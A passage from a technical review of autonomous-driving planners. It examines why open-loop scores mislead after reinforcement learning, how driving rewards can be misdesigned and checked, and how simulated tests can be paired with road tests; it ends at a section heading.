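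The table gives the average PDMS before and after optimisation. For TOAD, optimisation means search, and for the others it means reinforcement learning.

| Planner | Tracking | Change | Playback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
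| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

After reinforcement learning, three of the five planners did substantially better with tracking and substantially worse with playback. With tracking, where the controller drives, Qwen-Drive left the road in 66 of the 288 scenes before reinforcement learning and 27 afterwards. With playback, the number rose from 26 to 111. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), its developers' paper, credits reward-based training with improvements in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The tracking result is consistent with that claim, but the playback result shows how much the improvement depends on the test.

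Playback is unrealistic because no vehicle follows a plan perfectly. Before reinforcement learning, all four planners that went through it scored higher with playback than with tracking, so playback isn't simply a harsher test. Playback moves the car as a perfect controller would, so a planner that scores lower with playback than with tracking does worse when the car follows its plan more closely. Fitting a more responsive controller to such a planner could make the car less safe.

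The size of the reversal is a poor guide to crash rates. World Engine's developers chose the scenes because another planner had failed in them, each run lasts four seconds, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements without reacting to the car. The same three planners also got worse in earlier playback runs where traffic did react, so the fixed traffic is probably not the cause. But the 111 departures come from hard simulated cases, and nobody can convert them into departures per mile.

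### How replanning builds up speed

Qwen-Drive's reversal appeared when the planner kept replanning from the states it had reached. A poor first plan does not explain it, because when Zhu and colleagues froze that plan and let the car follow it for the full four seconds, switching from tracking to playback changed the reinforcement-trained version's score by only 0.005.

With playback, the speed at the start of each new plan is the speed that the previous plan gave for that moment. The change in speed from one step to the next therefore has two parts:

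change in speed = change the old plan intended + revision by the new plan

Suppose the old plan has the car going 7 m/s after half a second and 6 m/s after a full second. When the car reaches 7 m/s, the planner makes a new plan that raises the next speed from 6 to 9 m/s. The planned change was −1 m/s and the revision adds 3, so the car speeds up by 2 m/s. If this happens at every step, the car never slows down as planned.

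Qwen-Drive did this repeatedly. In the earlier playback runs, 83% of its plans after reinforcement learning had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But its revisions raised the planned speed by an average of 2.2 m/s, while those of the version that only imitated human drivers lowered it by an average of 0.3 m/s. All seven revisions were upward in 196 of 287 scenes after reinforcement learning, compared with one scene for the imitation version.

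In one scene that Zhu and colleagues show, the car accelerates from 18 to 62 km/h in four seconds and leaves the road at a junction. The imitation version reaches the same place later, at about 12 km/h, and stays on the road.

With tracking, Qwen-Drive's average revision was only +0.6 m/s. A plausible explanation is that the controller weakens each burst of speed before the planner replans, so the next plan starts from a calmer state. In NAVSIM's open-loop test, which scores a single plan, the bursts could not accumulate. Zhu and colleagues did not isolate which part of the smoothed motion matters, so they do not conclude that this is the cause. They also note that Qwen-Drive's executed path was closer to its planned path after reinforcement learning, so training does not always widen the gap between the two.

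### Why NoRD kept its gains

NoRD improved with both tracking and playback, and its plans became steadier. Unlike ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive, which can output any path, NoRD picks its paths from a fixed set derived from human driving. Reinforcement learning can change which path it picks but cannot add a strange one to the set.

NoRD also had more obvious faults to correct than Qwen-Drive. On NAVSIM's standard test set, reinforcement learning raised the share of NoRD's plans that passed the collision and road checks from 82% to 92%. PDMS counts progress as zero when a plan fails those checks, so NoRD's progress score rose by 0.09 even though its plans became slightly slower and shorter. Before reinforcement learning, 95% of Qwen-Drive's plans already passed, so it had fewer failures to fix and may have gained more from quirks of the score.

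TOAD's results count against the second explanation. TOAD started from a planner with a PDMS of about 0.95, which left little to fix, and still gained in both closed-loop tests. Like NoRD, it restricts its choice of path, in this case by penalizing unusual and uncomfortable paths. The restriction is therefore a more plausible explanation, but Zhu and colleagues treat it only as a possibility. Settling the question would require training the same planner with and without the restriction.

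Qwen-Drive had the largest reversal even though its reward included a term for staying close to the recorded human path. Small differences in action can add up over many decisions, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' counterexample, but this term only compares single plans with a human's path from a recorded starting point. It does not cover the situations that the planner's own driving leads to.

*NoRD* (2026) reports a PDMS of 0.856, well below the 0.905 that Zhu and colleagues measured for both ReCogDrive-2B and Qwen-Drive. With playback, NoRD scored higher than either, but a developer choosing by PDMS would have passed over it.

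### Whether a broader score helps

The extended score, EPDMS, closes the most obvious gap by multiplying the score by a driving-direction term. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to the same plans, ReCogDrive-2B's gain fell from 0.042 to 0.019. DiffusionDrive's fell from 0.029 to 0.003, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

The new terms also miss some violations. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), the direction term gives full marks for less than 2 metres of wrong-way travel and half marks for between 2 and 6 metres. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that EPDMS also excuses a violation if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. This avoids penalising a planner for errors in the map, but it also excuses the planner for repeating the human's real mistakes.

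The full EPDMS test has two stages. The planner first plans in a recorded scene, then in synthetic scenes where the car starts from a different position or angle. The test gives the most weight to the synthetic scenes that start closest to where the first plan ended, and multiplies the two stages' scores. This approximates closed-loop driving, because the planner has to handle situations near those it would have reached.

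Zhu and colleagues ran this test on 450 recorded scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones. The three planners whose gains had reversed now showed no clear change. Both ReCogDrive versions changed by −0.008 and Qwen-Drive by +0.003, while NoRD gained 0.079. The two-stage test therefore separated NoRD from the others, which ordinary PDMS had not done. But a developer would have concluded that reinforcement learning made no difference to the other three, even though it made them much worse when tested with playback.

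The "extended comfort" component did show a clear problem. It checks whether two consecutive plans lead to similar motion, so it detects a planner whose plans keep changing. On the synthetic scenes, it fell from 0.69 to 0.31 for ReCogDrive-2B, from 0.68 to 0.15 for the larger version and from 0.65 to 0.35 for Qwen-Drive, while NoRD's rose slightly. But it makes up only an eighth of the weighted average in EPDMS, so ReCogDrive-2B's fall could lower its score by no more than 0.05, which better progress can offset. Developers who look at the components separately would see a problem that is mostly hidden in the total.

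### Rankings in another simulator

Other evidence is more favourable to PDMS. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for eight planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, the closed-loop CARLA benchmark. The planners' rankings on the two benchmarks agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In a similar comparison of seven planners, an older measure, the distance between a plan and the path a human took, had no significant correlation with closed-loop scores.

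The individual components correlated less strongly with the Bench2Drive score, at 0.83 for progress and only 0.45 for collision avoidance. With eight planners, a correlation of 0.45 could easily be chance. The planners' collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, so there was little difference to rank them by. The overall agreement is therefore weak evidence about safety, since it may mostly reflect how well the planners make progress.

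SafeDrive is the clearest exception. Of the eight planners, it scored best on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and it ranked third on PDMS but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame overcautious driving, which they say Bench2Drive penalises, but this explanation doesn't fit their own data well. SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than two of the planners that overtook it in the Bench2Drive ranking, and the version of the Bench2Drive score used in the study leaves out the penalty for driving slowly.

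Wang and colleagues found the high correlation by comparing different planners, while Zhu and colleagues found the reversals by comparing each planner before and after optimisation. Better engineering can raise a planner's scores on both benchmarks, so the two scores can correlate across planners even if training a planner further on one doesn't improve the other. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction, and warn that the planners also differ in their sensors, model size and training data.

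The original validation of PDMS has a similar limit, as it did not test what happens once developers optimise for the score. *NAVSIM* compared PDMS with closed-loop scores for 151 planners and found that PDMS predicted those scores better than distance from the human path did. But none of the 114 learned planners had been trained on PDMS.

### Training on the consequences

If replanning exposes the problem, one remedy is to train planners in closed loop, where their actions affect the situations they face next. *World Engine* (2026) tests this with a reward that uses the structure and weights of PDMS but scores what happens as the planner drives. It starts with a planner trained to imitate human drivers, finds recorded scenes where that planner failed, and rebuilds them in the simulator. A learned traffic model then creates variations, such as a neighbouring car heading for the same spot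 as the planner's car.

The table compares this method with training on other data. "Success" is the share of difficult scenes in which the car drove for four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

| Further training on | PDMS, ordinary scenes (open loop) | PDMS, difficult scenes (open loop) | Success (closed loop) | Progress (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.856 | 0.471 | 73.7% | 0.467 |
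| Ordinary recordings | 0.877 | 0.494 | 69.6% | 0.510 |
| Difficult recordings | 0.885 | 0.592 | 73.4% | 0.519 |
| Synthetic replays of difficult scenes | 0.826 | 0.627 | 87.2% | 0.325 |
| Closed-loop driving in difficult scenes | 0.885 | 0.619 | 78.0% | 0.567 |
| Closed-loop driving with varied traffic | 0.890 | 0.598 | 88.9% | 0.477 |

Training on ordinary recordings raised both open-loop scores, but the closed-loop success rate fell by four percentage points. With 288 test scenes, a fall of that size could be due to chance. Training on difficult recordings gives clearer evidence that planners with similar open-loop scores can differ in closed-loop success. It raised the open-loop score on difficult scenes about as much as the full method did, but left the success rate unchanged, while the full method raised it by 15 points.

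The success rate alone can also be misleading, because a car can avoid most collisions over four seconds by hardly moving. With synthetic replays, the planner nearly matched the full method's success rate but made much less progress.

World Engine's planner, like NoRD, chooses from a fixed set of paths. Such a set may protect against the worst reversals, but it evidently doesn't ensure that open-loop gains carry over. The controller adds some uncertainty too, because *World Engine* says that a tracking controller executed the plans, but Zhu and colleagues report that the released code uses playback.

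*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in closed-loop tests of AutoVLA in scenes with pedestrians. Further open-loop training raised the model's pedestrian collision rate from 36% to 75%, and closed-loop training then lowered it to 12%. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators. Yet *LaWanle* notes that most training of this kind still uses recorded situations.

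Closed-loop training still relies on the simulator. World Engine's images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, and its developers say the traffic model is least accurate for pedestrians, cyclists and other unstructured road users. They also found repeated rounds of training tended to destabilise their small planner.

The researchers also tested the method on real roads, using a much larger planner that Huawei had trained on 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, further training reduced collisions with cars cutting in by 45.5%. The new planner then drove about 200 km around Shanghai without the safety driver intervening, while the original needed one intervention, when another car began to merge into its lane. This is the only evidence here from real traffic, and it is very weak, because a planner that needs one intervention every 200 km on average would still complete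 a drive of that length without any about 37% of the time.

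## Inspecting a reward before it is used

Zhu and colleagues found the reversals on NAVSIM only by running planners that were already trained. Some faults can be seen in the reward itself, before any policy learns from it and without a road test. The easiest way to look for them is to use the reward to score a few drives that everyone would rank the same way.

### Eight sanity checks

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail, and proposed eight checks for a reward. A reward that fails any of the first four has a definite flaw, while failing any of the other four is a warning to look more closely.

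| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the reviewed papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving, such as staying in the lane centre, and not only for results | At least 13 of 19 |
| 2. Order of preference | The reward ranks two drives the opposite way from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | All 9 |
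| 4. Loopholes | A policy can earn more by driving badly, for example by circling to collect progress again and again | No blatant cases |
| 5. Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something that matters, such as passenger comfort | Not counted |
| 6. Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as crash damage and repair costs | Not counted |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the policy behaves well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
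| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the time step, the discount factor or the rules for ending an episode | 9 of 10 |

Shaping a reward, for example by penalizing lane changes, speeds up learning, but that penalty also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Tuning a reward by trial and error fits it to one learning algorithm and one length of training, so it may not work with others.

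For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. The reward in the original CARLA paper gives about one point per metre, and its damage term subtracts at most 0.00002. A crash after half a kilometre therefore scores 501 points, and the parked car scores 0. One of the seven rewards that failed this check was for a racing game, where scoring a crash above staying parked matters less.

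### How many crashes a reward accepts

Two rewards passed the second check, and Knox and colleagues asked how much risk those two accept. Let G be the total reward for a drive. A policy that succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway earns the same on average as a parked car when

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Solving for p/(1 − p) gives the number of successful drives per crash at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

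successes per crash = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked))

One of the two rewards comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. The reward gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1. A success therefore scores 1.8 more than waiting, and a crash scores 9.1 less, about five times as large a difference. A policy that crashes slightly less often than once for every five successful crossings scores better than one that stays put.

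Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so this comes to one crash every 0.11 km. The table compares this rate with those for the other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, and for American teenagers. Knox and colleagues estimate that LeTS-Drive's reward allows 2,000 times as many crashes as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 has, and they assume that drinking multiplies the risk by 37. The figures for teenagers follow from those two numbers.

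| | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|
| Accepted by Isele and colleagues' reward | 0.11 |
| Accepted by LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest of the nine | 1.02 |
| Drunk driver aged 16 or 17 | about 2,000 |
| Sober driver aged 16 or 17 | about 75,000 |

The comparison is rough because the figures for human drivers include only crashes reported to the police, and because an intersection is more dangerous per kilometre than an average road. Neither difference is nearly large enough to explain a factor of 2,000.

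The collision penalty for the intersection task would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to match even the drunk teenager. A policy facing such a penalty may learn never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest that developers start from a policy that already drives well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value during training. They also suggest measuring every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so if an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, one death weighs as much as 580,000 hours of delay.

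The result also depends on how long the car has to wait. In the intersection task, the car loses 0.05 points for each second it waits. Without a time limit, waiting longer than about three and a half minutes would lose it more points than a crash. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same flaw in rewards for progress, where a car stuck behind an obstacle can lose less by hitting it than by waiting.

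### Running the checks on frames

The checks for shaping and double counting examine a reward's individual terms. A neural network has no list of terms, so these checks apply to the formula used to produce its labels. The checks for order, risk tolerance, loopholes and missing outcomes need only the network's output. Knox and colleagues propose their checks as a partial test of learned rewards, because developers rarely have the true reward to compare with.

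A developer can collect clips of a parked car, completed drives and drives that end in a crash, matched for street and weather. The reward model scores the frames. The developer then adds up the scores for each drive, including any separate reward for progress, and puts the totals into the formula above. To look for missing outcomes, the developer compares clips that differ in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. To look for loopholes, people watch the clips with the highest scores.

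The two benchmark formulas show what such a test can find. On CARLA's leaderboard, a car that hits another vehicle halfway along its route and stops there scores 50 × 0.59, or about 29, while a parked car scores 0. The infraction penalty alone gives the parked car a perfect 1. A reward model that has learned only this penalty can therefore pass the second check at first, then fail it once the developer adds a reward for progress.

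PDMS gives 0 for a serious collision, 7/12 for standing still on an open road and 1 for a perfect plan. Compared with standing still, a crash therefore loses 1.4 times as much as a perfect plan gains. A planner that crashes in five scenes out of twelve and is perfect in the rest scores the same as one that never moves. At 36 km/h, with four seconds per scene, the first planner crashes about once every 76 metres.

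The sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. The CARLA-trained model that Çakar and colleagues tested on YouTube videos gave expert driving an average score of 0.92 and crashes 0.54, a difference of 0.38. If a separate term added 0.05 per clip for progress, eight clips of progress would make up for a crash.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A few test drives cover only the situations that someone thought to test. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) proposes comparing a learned reward with a trusted one over a large set of situations, without training a policy on either.

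Training a policy on a learned reward and watching it drive can miss an error in the reward. Suppose a car should keep to its lane if it can, brake hard if the lane is blocked, and never swerve into oncoming traffic, but the learned reward ranks swerving above braking. The policy still drives perfectly as long as the lane is clear.

A direct comparison of rewards has to ignore differences that don't affect driving. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does adding a bonus for getting closer to the destination, if the car loses the bonus when it moves away. Such a bonus has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor, s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, and Φ assigns a number to each situation. Over a long drive, the bonuses cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting point.

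Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes these bonuses by replacing each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action, the capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards and turns it into a distance:

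distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The calculation is simpler for rewards that depend only on the frame the car has reached. The conversion then only shifts each reward by a constant, as *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out for CLIP rewards, so ρ is the plain correlation between the two sets of scores. For example, a trusted reward might give three frames of clear road 1 each, a near miss 0.5 and a crash 0, while a learned reward gives the clear frames 0.9 each, the near miss 0.8 and the crash 0.5. The correlation is 0.968, and the distance is √(0.032/2), or about 0.13.

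Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between the learned and true rewards limits how much true reward a policy can lose by following the learned one, but the limit is loose. When every reward has size 1, the limit is at least 16 × distance/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.13, the limit is more than 200, but no policy could lose more than 200 anyway.

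The experiments are more encouraging. In a simulated maze, an agent had to go around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues measured the distances between rewards in that maze, computing each distance on random movements, an expert's movements, and a mixture of both. They then moved the wall and trained new policies on each reward. In the last column, values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixed | True return after the wall moved |
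|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −22.7 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, those with a small distance from the true reward in the old maze gave good results in the new one. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to make the distance measure give a misleading result. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Experts almost never go there, so the two rewards look identical on their movements, yet a policy trained on Mirage fails completely. Recordings of careful drivers can hide the same kind of error,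 so the comparison also needs clips of bad driving.

### Transitions that cannot happen

For rewards that depend on both the old and the new situation, EPIC pairs situations at random. In traffic, such a pair would make every car jump to a new place from one moment to the next. A learned reward was not trained on such jumps, so its output for them can be arbitrary.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which works like EPIC except that it draws the next situation from a model of how the world moves. The paper compares the two measures in a task where an agent steers between bouncing balls, a crude stand-in for traffic. A reward learned from labels had a DARD distance of 0.03 from the true reward. Its EPIC distance was 0.69, almost as if the two rewards were unrelated, even though policies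 trained on the learned reward did at least as well as policies trained on the true one.

In a robot-arm task, EPIC ranked two rewards in the wrong order. It gave a distance of 0.18 for a reward whose policies scored 82, and 0.17 for one whose policies scored 33. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.050 and 0.064, but a developer who saw only those two distances would hardly expect such a large difference in performance.

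DARD is less reliable when neighbouring moments have nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison. This is likely with camera frames a tenth of a second apart. In a maze task, making the time step five times longer reduced one DARD distance from 0.195 to 0.016, so comparing frames half a second apart might help.

Wulfe and colleagues also give a driving example of how the measure can fail. If the world model never predicts a collision, two rewards that differ only in how they score collisions may look equivalent, unless the data include collisions. World models trained on competent driving fail to predict collisions in this way.

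Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), including Gleave, criticise both EPIC and DARD in *STARC*. They show that EPIC provides neither an upper nor a lower limit on the worst loss from optimising the wrong reward, as they define that loss, and note that DARD came with no such limit. For example, two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions lead to the same driving, yet the EPIC distance between them can be large. STARC measures also remove differences that average out over the possible next situations, and they provide both limits. In experiments, STARC measures followed the worst loss more closely than EPIC and DARD did.

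STARC, like DARD, depends on the environment's dynamics, so a distance computed with CARLA's traffic may not hold in real traffic. EPIC is designed to avoid this dependence. In one of Gleave and colleagues' examples, two rewards have the same best route on firm ground but different best routes if the agent can slip. EPIC gives a distance of 0.27 between them, although policies trained on firm ground would behave identically.

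### Disagreement among reward models

Without a trusted reward for comparison, a developer can look for unfamiliar frames by training several reward models on the same data, each from different random starting weights. Training pushes the models to agree only on frames like those in the data, so a wide spread of scores is a warning that a frame may be unfamiliar.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses several models that each output the probabilities that a situation is good, neutral or unsafe. It measures their disagreement as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between each model's output and the average of all the outputs. If one model gives a 90% chance of "unsafe" and another gives 10%, with the rest on "good", the disagreement is 0.37. If both give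 50%, the disagreement is 0, even though neither output favours "unsafe" or "good". It is also 0 if both give only a 1% chance of "unsafe" to a situation that is in fact unsafe.

On a vehicle, the models could score recorded footage, and people could label the frames where the scores differ most. This reveals less when the models are similar. For example, several copies of Video2Reward's prediction head would all receive the same frozen image features. If those features made a cyclist in low sun look like empty road, every copy would probably miss the cyclist. Reddy and colleagues describe the uncertainty of neural reward models as hard to estimate, especially early in training, and do not rely on disagreement alone.

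### Labelling imagined danger

In ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), people judge dangerous situations before any vehicle or robot enters them. A learned model of the world generates imagined behaviour, people label it, and the reward models learn from the labels. The method searches for four kinds of behaviour: where the reward models disagree most, where the predicted reward is highest, where it is lowest, and where the behaviour is least like anything labelled before. The search for high rewards is meant to expose reward hacking, because people will see bad behaviour that the reward models score highly.

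Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users, programs that label each situation correctly. In a navigation task, agents started far from a trap in training and close to it in testing. Agents trained with labels only for their own movements rarely encountered the trap in training. Their reward models identified none of the unsafe positions, and the agents failed in 75% of test runs. ReQueST's reward model identified all of the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. ReQueST also outperformed the alternatives in a simple top-down racing game.

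The imagined behaviour must be informative but realistic enough to judge. In the navigation task, the search worked when it could place the agent anywhere, including positions the agent could not have reached. In the racing game, sequences that were possible under the world model worked best.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with real people and first-person images. An agent had to collect apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty people spent 160 hours exploring the platform to provide data for the world model. People then drew a curve over each imagined clip to show how good or bad each moment was, which took only 10 hours.

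ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, which needed more than 900 falls even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the people exploring. However, the ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

Removing every fall from the world model's data made no significant difference to safety. This seems to conflict with ReSim, whose developers added crashes to the training data because a model trained on safe driving left them out. But in the task with falls, people gave low scores near the edge, so the agent could learn to stay away without ever seeing a fall. Tailgating similarly gives warning of a crash, but a child running out from between parked cars may not. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends partly on such nearly unsafe situations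 and on people being able to recognise danger.

People could also mark close passes in driving videos as dangerous, though CARLA's penalty formula ignores them. But they can judge only what the videos show, so they would miss any crash that the world model leaves out.

### Finding a reward to trust

EPIC, DARD and STARC need a second reward that is known to be good, as do some methods for catching reward hacking during training. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports that its six detectors caught 82% of cases in simulated tasks and that 78% of their alarms were correct. Two of the detectors compare the proxy with the true objective, which the researchers had defined for each task.

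Driving has no formal safety objective against which to check a learned reward. Abouelazm and colleagues find that neither ISO 26262 nor SOTIF, two safety standards for road vehicles, defines safety in a form that a reward could use, and they call for a framework for validating rewards. Wulfe and colleagues suggest a practical substitute, in which experts label a small set of drives by hand and a benchmark reward learns from those labels. If the benchmark is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.13 of the benchmark, the learned reward is within 0.18 of the true one, the sum of the two limits. Using this method still requires establishing how close the benchmark is to the true reward.

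When there is no benchmark, Gleave and colleagues propose grouping rewards from different methods, arguing that a large group is more likely to be right. That argument holds only if the methods make different mistakes. Reward models trained on CARLA's penalties can differ in architecture, size and starting weights and still all learn that passing a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare carries no penalty. The distances between them would be small and their disagreement low, and only labels from outside the simulator would reveal the error.

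## Pairing simulated tests with road tests

A road test supplies a label from outside the simulator but requires a car, a safety driver and time. Simulated tests take fewer resources but can be wrong. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine the two in *Sim2Val*. They run some events both on the road and in simulation, which nobody did in the Ford van trials, and measure how closely the results agree. They then use a larger number of simulated events to make their estimate of the road result more precise.

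Statisticians have long used this technique, called control variates, to reduce noise. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) applied it to a vehicle's crash rate, but only in simulation.

### How the estimator works

Suppose a developer wants to know the average gap between a car and the nearest other vehicle at intersections. Let F be the gap measured on the road and G the gap in a simulation of the same event. The developer has both numbers for n events, and only G for another k events. The estimate is

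average F − β × (average G over the n paired events − average G over the k other events)

where β is a weight. If the paired events have wider simulated gaps than the others, they were probably roomier than usual on the road too, so the formula lowers the estimate. With an average F of 10.5 metres, simulated averages of 11 and 10 metres and β = 0.8, the estimate is 9.7 metres. A constant error in the simulator cancels out. If every simulated gap is 2 metres too wide, both averages of G rise by 2 and their difference stays the same.

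The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is lowest when β = k/(n+k) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G). It is then

variance = Var(F)/n × (1 − ρ²·k/(n+k))

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. The first factor, Var(F)/n, is the variance from the road tests alone, and the second is the share that remains after adding simulation. If ρ = 1, the variance is Var(F)/(n+k), so each extra simulation is worth a full road test. If ρ = 0, the simulations contribute nothing.

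With ρ² = 0.568 and unlimited simulation, 43% of the variance remains. Without simulation, the developer would need about 2.3 times as many road tests to get the same precision. Because the formula squares the correlation, even unlimited simulation removes only a quarter of the variance at a moderate correlation of ρ = 0.5.

### Predicting one simulation from another

The value of 0.568 comes from an experiment that Luo and colleagues ran entirely in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives. They predicted closed-loop results from open-loop ones, which take less computation. Other road users reacted to the planner only in the closed-loop runs. F was an overall driving score at intersections, and G combined four open-loop measures, including collisions and distance from the human driver's path. The factor of 2.3 therefore describes a saving in closed-loop simulations.

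The correlation, ρ, varied by measure. It was only about 0.43 for whether the car came within one second of a collision at intersections, but 0.79 for distance from the human path near long vehicles. For the latter measure, 350 paired runs were as precise as 715 closed-loop runs alone.

Luo and colleagues raised the second correlation to 0.83 by training a small neural network to predict the closed-loop result from the open-loop measures and features of the scene. This reduced the number of paired runs to 303. A run used to train the network can't also count toward the estimate, so the network has to improve the correlation enough to make up for the lost data. Training it on other kinds of scene avoids this loss.

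### Predicting results on the road

The road experiment used an end-to-end policy, which goes from sensor data to driving without separate hand-built stages. A simulator rebuilt events from the policy's road tests, replayed the first two seconds of each recording and let the same policy drive for the next eight. Luo and colleagues compared the simulated and road drives on distance to the nearest other vehicle and average distance from the lane centre.

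| Events and measure | Paired tests | Extra simulations | Variance removed | Equivalent number of road tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections, nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 82.9% | 807 |
| Intersections, lane centring | 138 | 781 | 81.7% | about 750 |
| Curves, nearest vehicle | 75 | 423 | 69.5% | about 250 |
| Curves, lane centring | 75 | 423 | 74.3% | about 290 |

The correlation was above 0.9 for both measures, and 0.995 for the nearest vehicle at intersections. For that measure, the 95% interval for the average narrowed from 10.6 ± 2.0 to 9.6 ± 0.8, presumably in metres. With this many simulations, even a perfect simulator could remove only about 85% of the variance. Luo and colleagues print variances for lane centring on curves that imply a 92% reduction, so one of those variances is probably a misprint.

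These are large savings, but the simulator's task was fairly easy. It started from a recording of the same event, and the policy drove for only eight seconds. If the other cars repeated their recorded movements, the recording largely determined the final gap. The gap might be 3 metres in a queue and 40 on an empty street, almost regardless of how well the simulator reproduced the policy's driving.

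### When the simulator predicts little

A poor simulator does not bias the estimate, because the two averages of G have the same expected value whatever the correlation. When the correlation is low, the best β is close to zero, and the estimate is almost the plain average of the road tests.

Luo and colleagues show this with a four-legged robot whose simulated and real errors in following speed commands had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding 400 simulations to 200 paired tests reduced the variance by 0.3%. A trained network raised the correlation to 0.62 and cut the variance by 6%. They write that reaching this precision without simulation would take 38% more real tests, but that figure appears to leave out the 50 paired tests used to train the network. If all 200 are counted, the gain is equivalent to running about 6% more real tests.

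The estimate is reliable only if the paired and simulated events are random samples from the same driving conditions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect interesting or dangerous events instead. If the extra simulations come from denser traffic, where gaps are 2 metres shorter, and β = 0.85, the estimate is 1.7 metres too low, and the narrower interval makes it look more certain.

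Small samples cause another problem, because the developer also has to estimate the variance from the paired tests. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that the resulting interval may miss the true value more often than it should. In a test that used one simulator in place of reality, adding simulations made these misses more frequent.

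SureSim, an alternative method, gives valid confidence intervals for any number of tests. With 60 paired tests on a robot arm, it reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25% when the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, and by more than 20% when it was 0.59. But SureSim fixes the weight on simulated results at 1, so a poor simulator adds noise. When the correlation was −0.05, SureSim did no better than real trials alone.

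The same policy had a correlation of 0.59 when the tests included one difficult starting position for the objects, and −0.05 when they did not. The simulator showed that this position was harder, but it could not predict how well the arm would do from the easier ones. A driving simulator could similarly distinguish a queue from an empty street without predicting which gap is about to become dangerous.

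### Why a high correlation can miss a near-crash

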